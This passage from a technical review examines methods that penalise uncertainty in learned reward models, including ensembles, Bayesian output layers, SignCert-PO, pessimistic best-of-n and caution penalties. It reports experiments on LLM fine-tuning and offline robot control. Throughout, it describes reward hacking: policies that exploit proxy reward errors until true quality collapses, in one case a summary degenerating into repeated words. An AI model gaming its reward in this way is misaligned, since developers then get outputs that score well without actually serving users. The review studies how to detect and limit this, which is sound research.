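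A Bayesian output layer needs no ensemble. The developer fits its weights $\theta$ to the comparisons with a Gaussian prior, then approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centered on the fitted weights, with covariance $H^{-1}$. This is the Laplace approximation. For feature differences $z_i$ between winners and losers,

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top + \lambda_0 I, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x,y)},$$

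where $p_i$ is the fitted probability of the recorded choice, $\lambda_0$ is the strength of the prior and $u$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The formula for $u$ has the same form as the margin of Zhu and colleagues. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this method to an already trained reward model, whose output layer has only about 512 parameters.

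*RewardUQ* omits the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$, following earlier work that did so to save computation. Since these factors are never above 1/4, omitting them makes $u$ at most half as large as it should be in directions that the data cover well. A larger penalty weight can correct a uniform error in $u$, but not the error from treating close and lopsided comparisons alike.

The other problem is that, without a reference response $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the penalty includes uncertainty about the weights of features that depend only on the prompt. If this adds an independent standard deviation of 10, two responses with standard deviations of 1 and 3 end up at 10.05 and 10.44, and the penalty barely distinguishes them. Using $\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of $\phi(x,y)$ removes the problem because the prompt-only features cancel.

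*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same posterior for a response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt, so prompt-level constants cancel here too. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. If the estimated advantage is one posterior standard deviation from zero, its sign has a 16 percent chance of being wrong. At two standard deviations, the chance is about 2 percent. Replacing each advantage with its posterior mean reproduces the ordinary update, so uncertainty has no effect on training unless some rule penalizes it.

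A quantile model predicts several points of a reward distribution, such as its 10th and 50th percentiles, instead of a single score. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Dorka that trains a policy on the lower quantiles. Such a distribution may largely describe disagreement among people, which more data would not remove. If half of all people rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, the 10th percentile stays at 0 even after a million ratings, when the average is known to be almost exactly 2. Such a low quantile is therefore not a lower confidence bound on average reward, though it may be useful to a developer who wants to avoid divisive responses.

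Weight averaging does not provide an uncertainty estimate. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and sometimes the starting checkpoint, then averages their weights into a single model. This works because models with shared pretraining usually have weights close enough that the averaged model is at least as accurate as the individual models are on average.

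The merged model's score is, to a first approximation, the average of the members' scores. In a simplified two-layer model, however, Ramé and colleagues find that a feature learned by a fraction $p$ of the training runs gets weight $p$ when the developer averages scores and $p^2$ when the developer averages the models' weights. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore gets weight 0.04 instead of 0.2, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight. The merged model takes as much compute to run as a single reward model, but the developer can't tell from its single score whether the members disagreed. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, get the variety from within one model by training eight copies of its feed-forward layers together and then merging them, which also produces one score with no margin.

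### Confidence bounds and heuristics

| Estimate | The margin is wide when | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Linear confidence ellipsoid | Few comparisons test a feature direction | Proven bound if the features and preference model are right |
| Bayesian output layer | Few comparisons test a feature direction | Approximate bound under the same conditions, for a response chosen in advance |
| Ensemble, LoRA ensemble | Members disagree | Heuristic |
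| Monte Carlo dropout | Scores vary as parts of the network switch off | Heuristic |
| Quantile model | The predicted reward distribution is wide | Measure of risk, not a bound on the average |
| Weight averaging | There is no margin | No uncertainty estimate |

Subtracting 1.645 posterior standard deviations gives a 95 percent lower bound only for a response chosen in advance, but optimization selects responses using their scores. A bound that holds for every possible feature vector at once requires subtracting about 24 standard deviations with 512 features and 65 with 4,096. Penalties that large would rule out almost any change to the policy, so developers use far smaller ones, which don't provide this guarantee.

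The minimum of an ensemble's scores would be a lower bound on a response's true reward under strong assumptions. If each of five members were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a response, independently of the others, all five would overestimate it, making the minimum too high, only once in 32 times. With 100 independent candidates, though, the minimum would be too high for at least one of them 96 percent of the time. Members trained on the same comparisons are also not independent, and their shared errors are a major weakness of the approach.

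Developers have no theory to set the penalty weight, so they tune it. Coste and colleagues chose $\lambda=0.5$ for best-of-n because it gave the highest gold reward, and found that many other values worked nearly as well. Outside such experiments there is no gold model, so a developer would need new human judgments of the trained policy's responses to tune the weight.

*RewardUQ* checks the uncertainty margins on held-out comparisons. It uses each pair's upper and lower reward estimates to bound the probability that one response wins, then measures how far the observed win rates fall outside those bounds. The average distance outside the bounds is below 0.01 for the Qwen models whose calibration it examines. When *RewardUQ* also scored the methods on accuracy and confidence, none was best in every setting, but the Bayesian output layer was best in most. Methods that keep the language model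 frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model.

A low violation rate is weak evidence that the bounds are good, since very wide bounds would also have one. These bounds are wider than necessary because they add the two responses' margins, as if both rewards took their least favorable values at once. The comparisons also come from existing datasets, so a weight that works for them may be too small for the unusual responses that optimization produces.

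## How much do these penalties reduce overoptimization in language models?

A well-calibrated margin is useful only if the policy trained with it gives better responses. Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensemble penalties in RLHF, using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues.

### The first systematic test

The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and tools for simulating RLHF. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the response with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. Coste and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on these labels, usually in ensembles of five. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran the experiments with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. They then optimized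 against the proxies using best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, and 3,000 steps of PPO.

With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with flipped labels (the abstract gives 70). Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimization. The plain mean overoptimized only with flipped labels, so with clean labels much of the gain seems to come from combining five models rather than from pessimism.

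PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered its final gold score. The pessimistic rules were plausibly not enough alone because an ensemble penalizes only responses that its members score differently. A policy that moves far enough from its starting point may find responses that every member scores too highly, and even a weak KL penalty makes that less likely.

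The variance penalty did at least keep the policy away from responses on which the ensemble members disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance among their reward estimates grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized the mean estimate, but by only 20 percent under the penalty. An ensemble of four worked about as well as one of five, but an ensemble of three was noticeably worse. Ensembles still helped when each reward model was nearly as large as the policy.

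The percentages probably overstate the method's benefit a little. They compare scores at the end of optimization, when the score from optimizing a single reward model may have fallen well below its peak, so stopping earlier could have achieved part of the same gain. A percentage change in reward also depends on the reward scale's zero point.

### Mixed results in later tests

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest to a failed replication. It compares several methods on TL;DR summaries and AlpacaFarm, again scoring outputs with gold models. The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning against a single reward model. The ensemble method uses the mean score of three reward models minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

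The paper also proposes a method of its own, SignCert-PO, which applies pessimism to a response's advantage. Let $A_j$ be the advantage of response $j$ over the other responses sampled for the same prompt, $h_j$ its last-layer features and $\bar h$ the average features of the group. If the reward model's final weights could be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ in any direction, the advantage could be wrong by up to $\epsilon\|h_j-\bar h\|$. SignCert-PO therefore trains on

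$$\tilde A_j = A_j - \mathrm{sign}(A_j)\;\epsilon\,\|h_j-\bar h\|.$$

This is a lower bound for responses that look better than average and an upper bound for those that look worse. It doesn't need the preference data, but unlike the confidence ellipsoid, it allows the same error in every direction, no matter how thoroughly the comparisons tested that direction.

The table gives win rates against reference responses, in percent.

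| Task and policy | Before RL | Single reward model | Penalized ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
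| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On TL;DR, the penalized ensemble did worse than a single reward model with all four policies, and one of its summaries degenerates into repeating the word "help". On AlpacaFarm, it did better than a single reward model, but only because ordinary training made the policy worse. With the penalty, the policy stayed about as good as it was before training.

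These results don't show that ensembles fail in general. Four of the six ensemble figures come from a single run. The ensemble's members were also smaller than the single reward model, although an ensemble of three full-size members did no better on TL;DR with Pythia 1B (5.9 percent, also from one run). The paper lists the settings it tried for AdvPO and SignCert-PO but no range of penalty weights for the ensemble, so a poorly chosen weight could explain the ensemble's poor results.

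Pessimism worked best alongside a KL penalty in the SignCert-PO experiments, as Coste and colleagues had also found. When the KL weight was only 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and ordinary training.

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles still help when new comparisons keep arriving. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with the same gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model on them. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights of all the reward models so far was not significantly better than using the latest one. Training one reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round worked better. With 160-million-parameter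 reward models, taking the mean or minimum score improved more than the other methods, and by the fourth round both performed almost as well as pooling.

The reward models in this ensemble were trained on responses from different policies, so the ensemble differs somewhat from the kind Coste and colleagues tested. But the results suggest that collecting new comparisons helps more than combining old reward models cautiously. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive with every method of combining the data or reward models. Wolf and colleagues still found some overoptimization after four rounds, and the gains had leveled off after the third.

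A plain average can be overoptimized even when it combines unrelated models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward is four language models' average confidence that a solution is good. The four come from different families, and one is the model being trained. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The reward had no penalty for disagreement, but such a penalty would not help with flaws that all the models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that shared flaws remain even in ensembles with varied pretraining.

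### When more samples hurt

Best-of-n involves no training, which makes it easier to analyze. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given and let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses to a prompt. (Huang was also the first author of the work on χPO.) Because best-of-n makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy, the earlier Cauchy-Schwarz argument limits the average error on the responses it returns to $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its loss relative to a target policy with average density ratio $C$ is at most

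$$\frac{R\,C}{n} + \sqrt n\,\varepsilon,$$

where $R$ is the range of the reward. The first term falls as $n$ grows because a good response becomes more likely to appear among the samples. The second rises because an overrated one does too. With $R=1$, $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum is 0.19 at $n=160$, 0.33 at $n=1{,}000$ and 1.0 at $n=10{,}000$, which is the whole range of the reward.

The second term reflects a loss that can actually occur. Suppose the reward model is exact except on responses that together make up $1/n$ of the reference policy's output, which it overrates by $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. Its root-mean-square error is then exactly $\varepsilon$. The $n$ samples include at least one of these responses about 63 percent of the time, and choosing it can lower the true reward by nearly $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$.

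With the best choice of $n$, the worst-case loss of best-of-$n$ shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. No method can guarantee a loss below about $\frac14\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, so there is room for improvement. Reducing $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 10 lowers the best-of-$n$ bound by a factor of 4.6 and the lower limit by a factor of 10.

Huang and colleagues reach that limit, up to a constant, with a pessimistic sampling rule. It aims to return each response with probability

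$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the policy that maximizes learned reward minus $\beta$ times the χ²-divergence, so the rule applies the penalty behind χPO without any training. To draw from it, the system samples $n$ responses and finds the $\lambda$ for which the factors $\max\{0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average one. It then goes through a second batch of samples, accepts each with probability proportional to its factor, and returns the first that it accepts.

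Suppose the reference policy has only five possible responses, all equally likely. The rule would return them this often:

| Learned reward | $\beta=0.02$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 40% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the smallest $\beta$ the rule always returns the top response, but unlike best-of-n, it makes no response more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference policy. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.02$, that limit is 51 times. Suppose a bad response has the highest learned reward, and the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 tries. Best-of-10,000 returns it 63 percent of the time. The ideal pessimistic policy returns it at most 0.51 percent of the time, and drawing more samples only brings the system closer to that policy.

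The loss of the pessimistic rule is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt C\,\varepsilon + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

once $n$ exceeds roughly $R/\beta$. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes all three terms equal. As with χPO, a developer knows neither $C$ nor $\varepsilon$ and has to tune $\beta$, but no longer has to worry about choosing too large an $n$.

The improvement was modest in experiments by Huang and colleagues. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to compare the pessimistic rule with best-of-8,192 on three sets of math and science questions with four reward models. The pessimistic rule was more accurate in eight of the twelve combinations, but only one difference clearly exceeded the reported uncertainty. That difference was on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-n was 5.6 percent below the reference policy's accuracy and the pessimistic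 rule was 0.9 percent above it. The comparison also used the best $\beta$ for the pessimistic rule but a fixed $n$ for best-of-n.

They attribute the small differences to each answer being either right or wrong. The best policy then draws from the correct responses and raises the probability of each by the same factor, so its average and maximum density ratios are equal. In theory, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is already close to optimal in that case.

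### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this sampling rule too conservative because it limits departures from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They instead subtract a separate penalty from each response's score. They adapt it from curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which give a learner a bonus for visiting situations that a small network predicts badly. They turn that bonus into a penalty, just as a lower confidence bound subtracts the uncertainty that an exploration bonus adds.

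Their method, called caution, starts from a frozen reward model and takes the output of one of its hidden layers, $T(x,y)$. A second, usually simpler network $P(x,y)$ learns to reproduce this output on responses that the language model gives to ordinary training prompts. This takes no preference labels. The second network becomes accurate on typical responses and tends to make larger errors on unusual ones, so best-of-n can select by

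$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2.$$

In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions, OASST scored the answers, and $n$ went up to 512. The predictor learned only from GSM8K responses. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best $n$ and at $n=512$.

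| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

Caution removes most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues report that caution's best result is a relative improvement of 4.2 percent over the reward model's best result and 15.5 percent over its final result. At $n=512$, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

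More surprisingly, the last row shows that ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response works best on the two harder datasets. There, the penalty helps more by replacing a misleading reward than by correcting a useful one, so it might help less with a better reward model. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In the example that Yu and colleagues analyze, the penalty lowers the rank of a long, wrong solution that ignores the required answer format and raises the rank of a short, correct one that follows it.

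The penalty relies on the predictor being accurate on typical responses but less accurate on unusual ones. Larger predictors reproduced the hidden layer more accurately but led to worse selections, because they were also accurate on unusual responses. Predicting the reward model's own features gave 81.0 percent accuracy on GSM8K at $n=512$, while predicting the output of a random network, a common choice in curiosity methods, gave at most 74.9 percent.

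Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n when rewards are linear and the features of responses are normally distributed. They assume that the reward model is right about familiar features and wrong only about others, which don't affect the true reward. If the two kinds of feature vary independently and contribute equally to the variance of the learned reward, best-of-n achieves about 71 percent of the possible gain, while caution approaches all of it as $n$ grows. Real reward models can also be wrong about familiar features. For example, if a language model's typical answers are long and the reward model overrates length, long answers look familiar, so the penalty does little to correct the error.

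A program can check the answers to questions like these, so training does not need a learned reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning stage used only prompts with programmatic checks. This let the developers avoid training a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal. Summaries and open-ended advice have no such check, so researchers use gold models for these tasks.

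### What gold scores leave out

Scoring policies with a gold model does not expose the gold model's own errors. If it overrates long answers, a policy that learns to ramble will score well. The gold model and the proxies can also make the same mistakes because their pretraining and instructions are similar. These shared mistakes hide overoptimization, and they are probably most common when scoring policies far from the reference, whose responses are unlike those either model was trained on.

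Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels makes the test harder but not fully realistic. Random flips don't favor any particular kind of response, so they average out in a larger dataset. But if annotators share a preference for confident-sounding answers, a reward model trained on more of their comparisons will learn that preference more reliably.

Asking a different judge is a partial check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model unrelated to the others, judge the Pythia 1B policies:

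| Training method | Win rate, gold model | Win rate, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 21.0% | 13.3% |
| Penalized ensemble | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 25.1% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 43.7% |

The methods rank in the same order, which suggests that the gold model can rank methods this far apart. But AdvPO's lead over ordinary training falls from 26 points to 12, partly because Gemma scores more harshly. Both judges are language models, so the check cannot detect preferences that language models share but people don't.

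Tuning on the gold model also biases results upward, through the optimizer's curse. Coste and colleagues chose the KL weight for their main PPO comparison by final gold score, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* selected every method's settings by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. With 512 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 2.2 points. If six settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look 2.8 points better than it is, on average. Using the same prompts for every setting makes the errors correlated and the bias smaller. A bias of this size hardly matters for a 39-point lead, but it could explain SignCert-PO's 1.3-point lead with the largest Qwen policy.

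The choice of stopping point matters more. The win rate of the Pythia 1B policy trained on a single reward model fell from a peak of 55.8 percent to 21.0 percent by the end of training, while SignCert-PO's fell from 62.1 to 60.0. The peaks differ by about 6 points, so most of SignCert-PO's 39-point lead at the end comes from avoiding a collapse. That is still valuable, because outside such experiments a developer has no gold score to show when to stop.

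### The price of too large a penalty

A large penalty keeps the policy close to responses it already gives. In the bound for the pessimistic sampling rule, this drawback appears as the term $\beta C$, which is largest for target policies that differ most from the reference. In the five-response table, the rule with $\beta=0.5$ returns one of the two best responses only 68 percent of the time, even if the learned rewards are exactly right.

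The SignCert-PO experiments measure the downside on TL;DR. Their strength setting is the share of responses whose estimated advantage the method reverses because the margin is larger than it. Reward accuracy is how often the proxy agrees with the gold model about the policy's own responses, averaged over training. All figures are percentages.

| Share reversed | Pythia 1B, win rate | Pythia 1B, reward accuracy | Qwen2.5 1.5B, win rate | Qwen2.5 1.5B, reward accuracy |
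|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.0 | 52.9 | 66.9 | 65.8 |
| 10 | 20.3 | 60.6 | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| 20 | 30.1 | 60.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |
| 30 | 49.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| 40 | 60.0 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 71.0 |
| 50 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 53.6 | 71.7 |

For both policies, the reward model is most accurate under the strongest penalty, because the policy stays among responses that are easy to judge. But the Pythia policy's responses are best at 40 percent, and any amount of pessimism lowers the Qwen policy's win rate. One setting nearly triples the Pythia policy's win rate but lowers the Qwen policy's by about 7 points. The Qwen policy's reward model was more accurate to begin with, so the penalty had fewer errors to prevent and mostly held back real improvements.

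## Does pessimism about learned rewards help in simulated control tasks?

In a control task, such as making a simulated robot walk, an offline learner can mispredict the consequences of its actions as well as the rewards. Most offline methods already guard against the first kind of error by avoiding states and actions that the data don't contain. This avoidance has a large effect, so an experiment on reward pessimism has to separate the two effects.

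### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies with five offline methods, training many of the policies on deliberately wrong rewards. These rewards were zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs flipped. In Hopper, a task where a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling over, policies trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policies that had produced the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

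A pessimistic method can learn to keep a robot upright even when the recorded rewards contain no information about staying upright. This is because the recording stops when the robot falls, and the method assumes the worst possible reward for the steps that are missing. Suppose an episode should last 200 steps, every recorded reward is zero, and the method assumes a reward of −1 for each missing step. A policy that falls after 50 steps then scores −150, and one that stays up for the whole episode scores 0.

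This works only if an agent that stays within the data also does well. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, every recorded episode lasts 1,000 steps, so bad runs are no shorter than good ones. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitating the data. Such agents also did worse on Hopper datasets that mix the behavior of many policies, since there are many ways to stay within such data.

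Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran into the same problem while looking for tasks to test their method, OPRL, on. OPRL trains several reward models, finds pairs of recorded segments on which the models disagree, and collects preferences between them. It then trains a policy offline on the learned reward. OPRL uses the disagreement only to choose which segments to compare and doesn't lower any reward because of it, so it is not pessimistic about rewards.

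Before testing OPRL, the researchers replaced every reward in each of 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, with that dataset's average reward. The table shows some of the results on the same scale as their main experiment, where 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 is the score of a random policy. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Dataset | Constant reward | Learned reward, random questions | Learned reward, questions chosen by disagreement |
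|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, small | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Maze, medium | −16 | 72 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah, data from a random policy | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah, data from a mediocre policy | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| Hopper, data from a mediocre policy | 104 | 90 | 94 |

In the mazes, 10 to 15 comparisons were enough to recover most of the value of the true reward, and a constant reward was nearly useless. On Hopper, the constant reward beat both learned rewards, so a score of 94 there does not show that the reward model is good. This is partly because the policy-learning method imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. When every reward is zero, it becomes plain imitation.

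The labels in these experiments came from the simulator's true reward. Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which six people made the comparisons for the medium maze. The resulting policy scored 87 on the table's scale, about the same as with simulated labels.

Choosing questions by disagreement doesn't always help. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares OPRL with a plain reward model on three robot-arm tasks, using 500 comparisons each. OPRL's success rates were 10, 30 and 6 percent, against 15, 43 and 6 percent for the plain model.

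### What a penalty can appear to fix

Suppose a robot's familiar route, the one in the data, has a true reward of 8 and an unfamiliar route has a true reward of 3. The learned reward is pure noise and favors each route half the time, so a learner that maximizes it averages 5.5. An ensemble of reward models will probably disagree more about the unfamiliar route. If so, a large enough penalty on disagreement makes the learner take the familiar route every time, raising its average to 8.

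The penalty helped by making the learner ignore the reward and copy good data, not by protecting it from errors in a useful reward model. If the familiar route were worth 3 and the other 8, the same penalty would lower the average from 5.5 to 3.

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline method on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They also propose a score for how much a dataset favors policies that merely stay within it:

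$$\frac{J^\star}{J^\star - J_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where $J^\star$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the wrong rewards still gives 80, the score is 5. If it gives 20, the score is 1.25. A benchmark with a high score can hardly tell a good reward model from a bad one.

To test whether the reward penalty corrects errors in the learned reward, an experiment could train reward models on the real preference labels and again on shuffled ones, then train policies with and without the penalty in each case. The offline algorithm, including how strongly it discourages visits to unfamiliar states, would stay the same in all four runs. If the penalty helps as much with shuffled labels as with real ones, the benefit comes from keeping the policy near the data. This can still be useful when the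 data are good, but imitation would provide much of it without any preference labels.

### Separate penalties for rewards and consequences

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, come close to such a design, because their method has a separate penalty for each kind of uncertainty. They train five reward models and five models of how the world responds to actions, each on a bootstrap sample of its data. The final policy maximizes the total over an episode of

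$$\hat R - \lambda_R u_R - \lambda_T u_T.$$

At each step, $\hat R$ is the average predicted reward and $u_R$ is the largest difference between any two reward models' predictions. The term $u_T$ is the corresponding difference for the transition models, multiplied by the maximum reward. Pace and colleagues set $\lambda_R=0.1$ and $\lambda_T=0.5$ in two small tasks, and both to 1 in a simulation of sepsis treatment.

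Sim-OPRL uses pessimistic reward estimates to choose the final policy but not to choose which trajectories to compare. It finds policies that are best under one of the reward models, simulates trajectories from them and requests comparisons for the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. The table shows how many comparisons it took to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

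| Task | OPRL, questions chosen by disagreement | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Star MDP, a toy problem with a few states | 30 | 4 |
| Gridworld, 4 by 4 | 66 | 49 |
| Maze with four rooms | 53 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, data from a random policy | 71 | 50 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 |

Better-chosen queries substantially reduce the number of preferences needed. Pace and colleagues built their version of OPRL into the same pessimistic framework, so the table doesn't compare policies with and without a reward penalty.

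The only experiment that removes pessimism from the final policy is an ablation on the toy problem. Performance drops, but the ablation removes the reward and transition penalties together. The danger in that problem is a state that the data don't show how to reach, and a learner that is pessimistic about transitions would avoid it even if it knew the true reward. The drop therefore probably comes from losing the transition penalty. Setting $\lambda_R$ to zero while keeping $\lambda_T$ unchanged would have measured the effect of reward pessimism.

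These tasks would suit that test because the learned reward clearly matters in them. With 30 comparisons on HalfCheetah, the policy scored 17 with random comparisons and 49 with Sim-OPRL. Reward and transition uncertainty also interact. In the theory, the number of comparisons needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows as $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$, where $\epsilon_T$ is the loss due to transition errors alone. If those errors lower the score by 10 points, coming within 20 points of the best policy takes four times as many comparisons as it would with a perfect transition model.

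In tasks that can end early, a penalty at every step can make failing score better than surviving. Suppose the learned reward is 0.1 per step and the penalty is 0.2. A policy that survives 200 steps then scores −20, while one that fails after 50 steps scores −5. Comparisons of equally long trajectories can't correct this, because adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the difference between their totals. Developers therefore have to set that constant some other way, or the size of the penalty may determine whether surviving scores better than failing early.

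A later method also combines two kinds of uncertainty, but in a different setting. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by

$$1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h),$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among several value estimates and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated annotators who rate rewards numerically. The agent explores freely and sees no comparisons, so the experiment tests neither offline learning nor a reward learned from preferences.

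In the largest gridworld, the agent could collect 4 points from each of several traps or 10 from the goal. Over the last 100 episodes, discounting reduced trap visits by 93.6 percent, from about 4,290 to 274. At 4 points each, 274 visits would bring in about 11 points per episode, but the agent's average reward was only 1.23, so it seems to have rarely reached the goal. An agent that never moved would have avoided the traps completely, so fewer trap visits are weak evidence of a better policy.

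### An adversary that changes the values

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the most direct test of a method with a proof. Their algorithm, APPO, replaces FREEHAND's confidence set with an adversary that pays for changing the fitted reward $\hat r$. Against a policy $\pi$, the adversary picks the reward $r$ that minimizes

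$$J(\pi;r) - J(\mu;r) + \lambda\,\mathbb E_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\Big|\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\big]\Big|,$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data. The last term is the price, and computing it takes recorded trajectories but no further preference labels.

The proof requires $\lambda$ to be larger than the best policy's trajectory density ratio $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$. The adversary can undervalue that policy by at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ times the average change on recorded pairs, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty at least as large as the undervaluation.

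Estimating $J(\pi;r)$ would normally require running the policy. APPO avoids this by letting the adversary choose a value function $f$, which assigns each action the total reward expected from that step onward. The policy's advantage over the data policy is then

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[f_h(s,\pi)-f_h(s,a)\big],$$

where $f_h(s,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions $\pi$ would take in state $s$. The learner can estimate this from recorded states alone. The reward at each step is implied by $f$ as the current value minus the expected value one step later.

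The number of comparisons in APPO's guarantee grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, as in FREEHAND's. The number of unlabeled trajectories grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, a tradeoff for making the algorithm practical to run.

The experiments used eight robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons of 25-step segments, labeled using the simulator's true reward. The baseline used the same reward model without the adversary and trained its policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common offline method. The table gives success rates with 1,000 comparisons, averaged over five runs.

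| Task | True reward, IQL | Learned reward, IQL | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 88% | 8% | 59% |
| Press button behind a wall | 56% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Turn dial | 75% | 69% | 81% |
| Close box | 93% | 27% | 34% |
| Open drawer | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Pull lever | 98% | 89% | 77% |
| Sweep into hole | 79% | 26% | 18% |
| Sweep | 98% | 88% | 17% |
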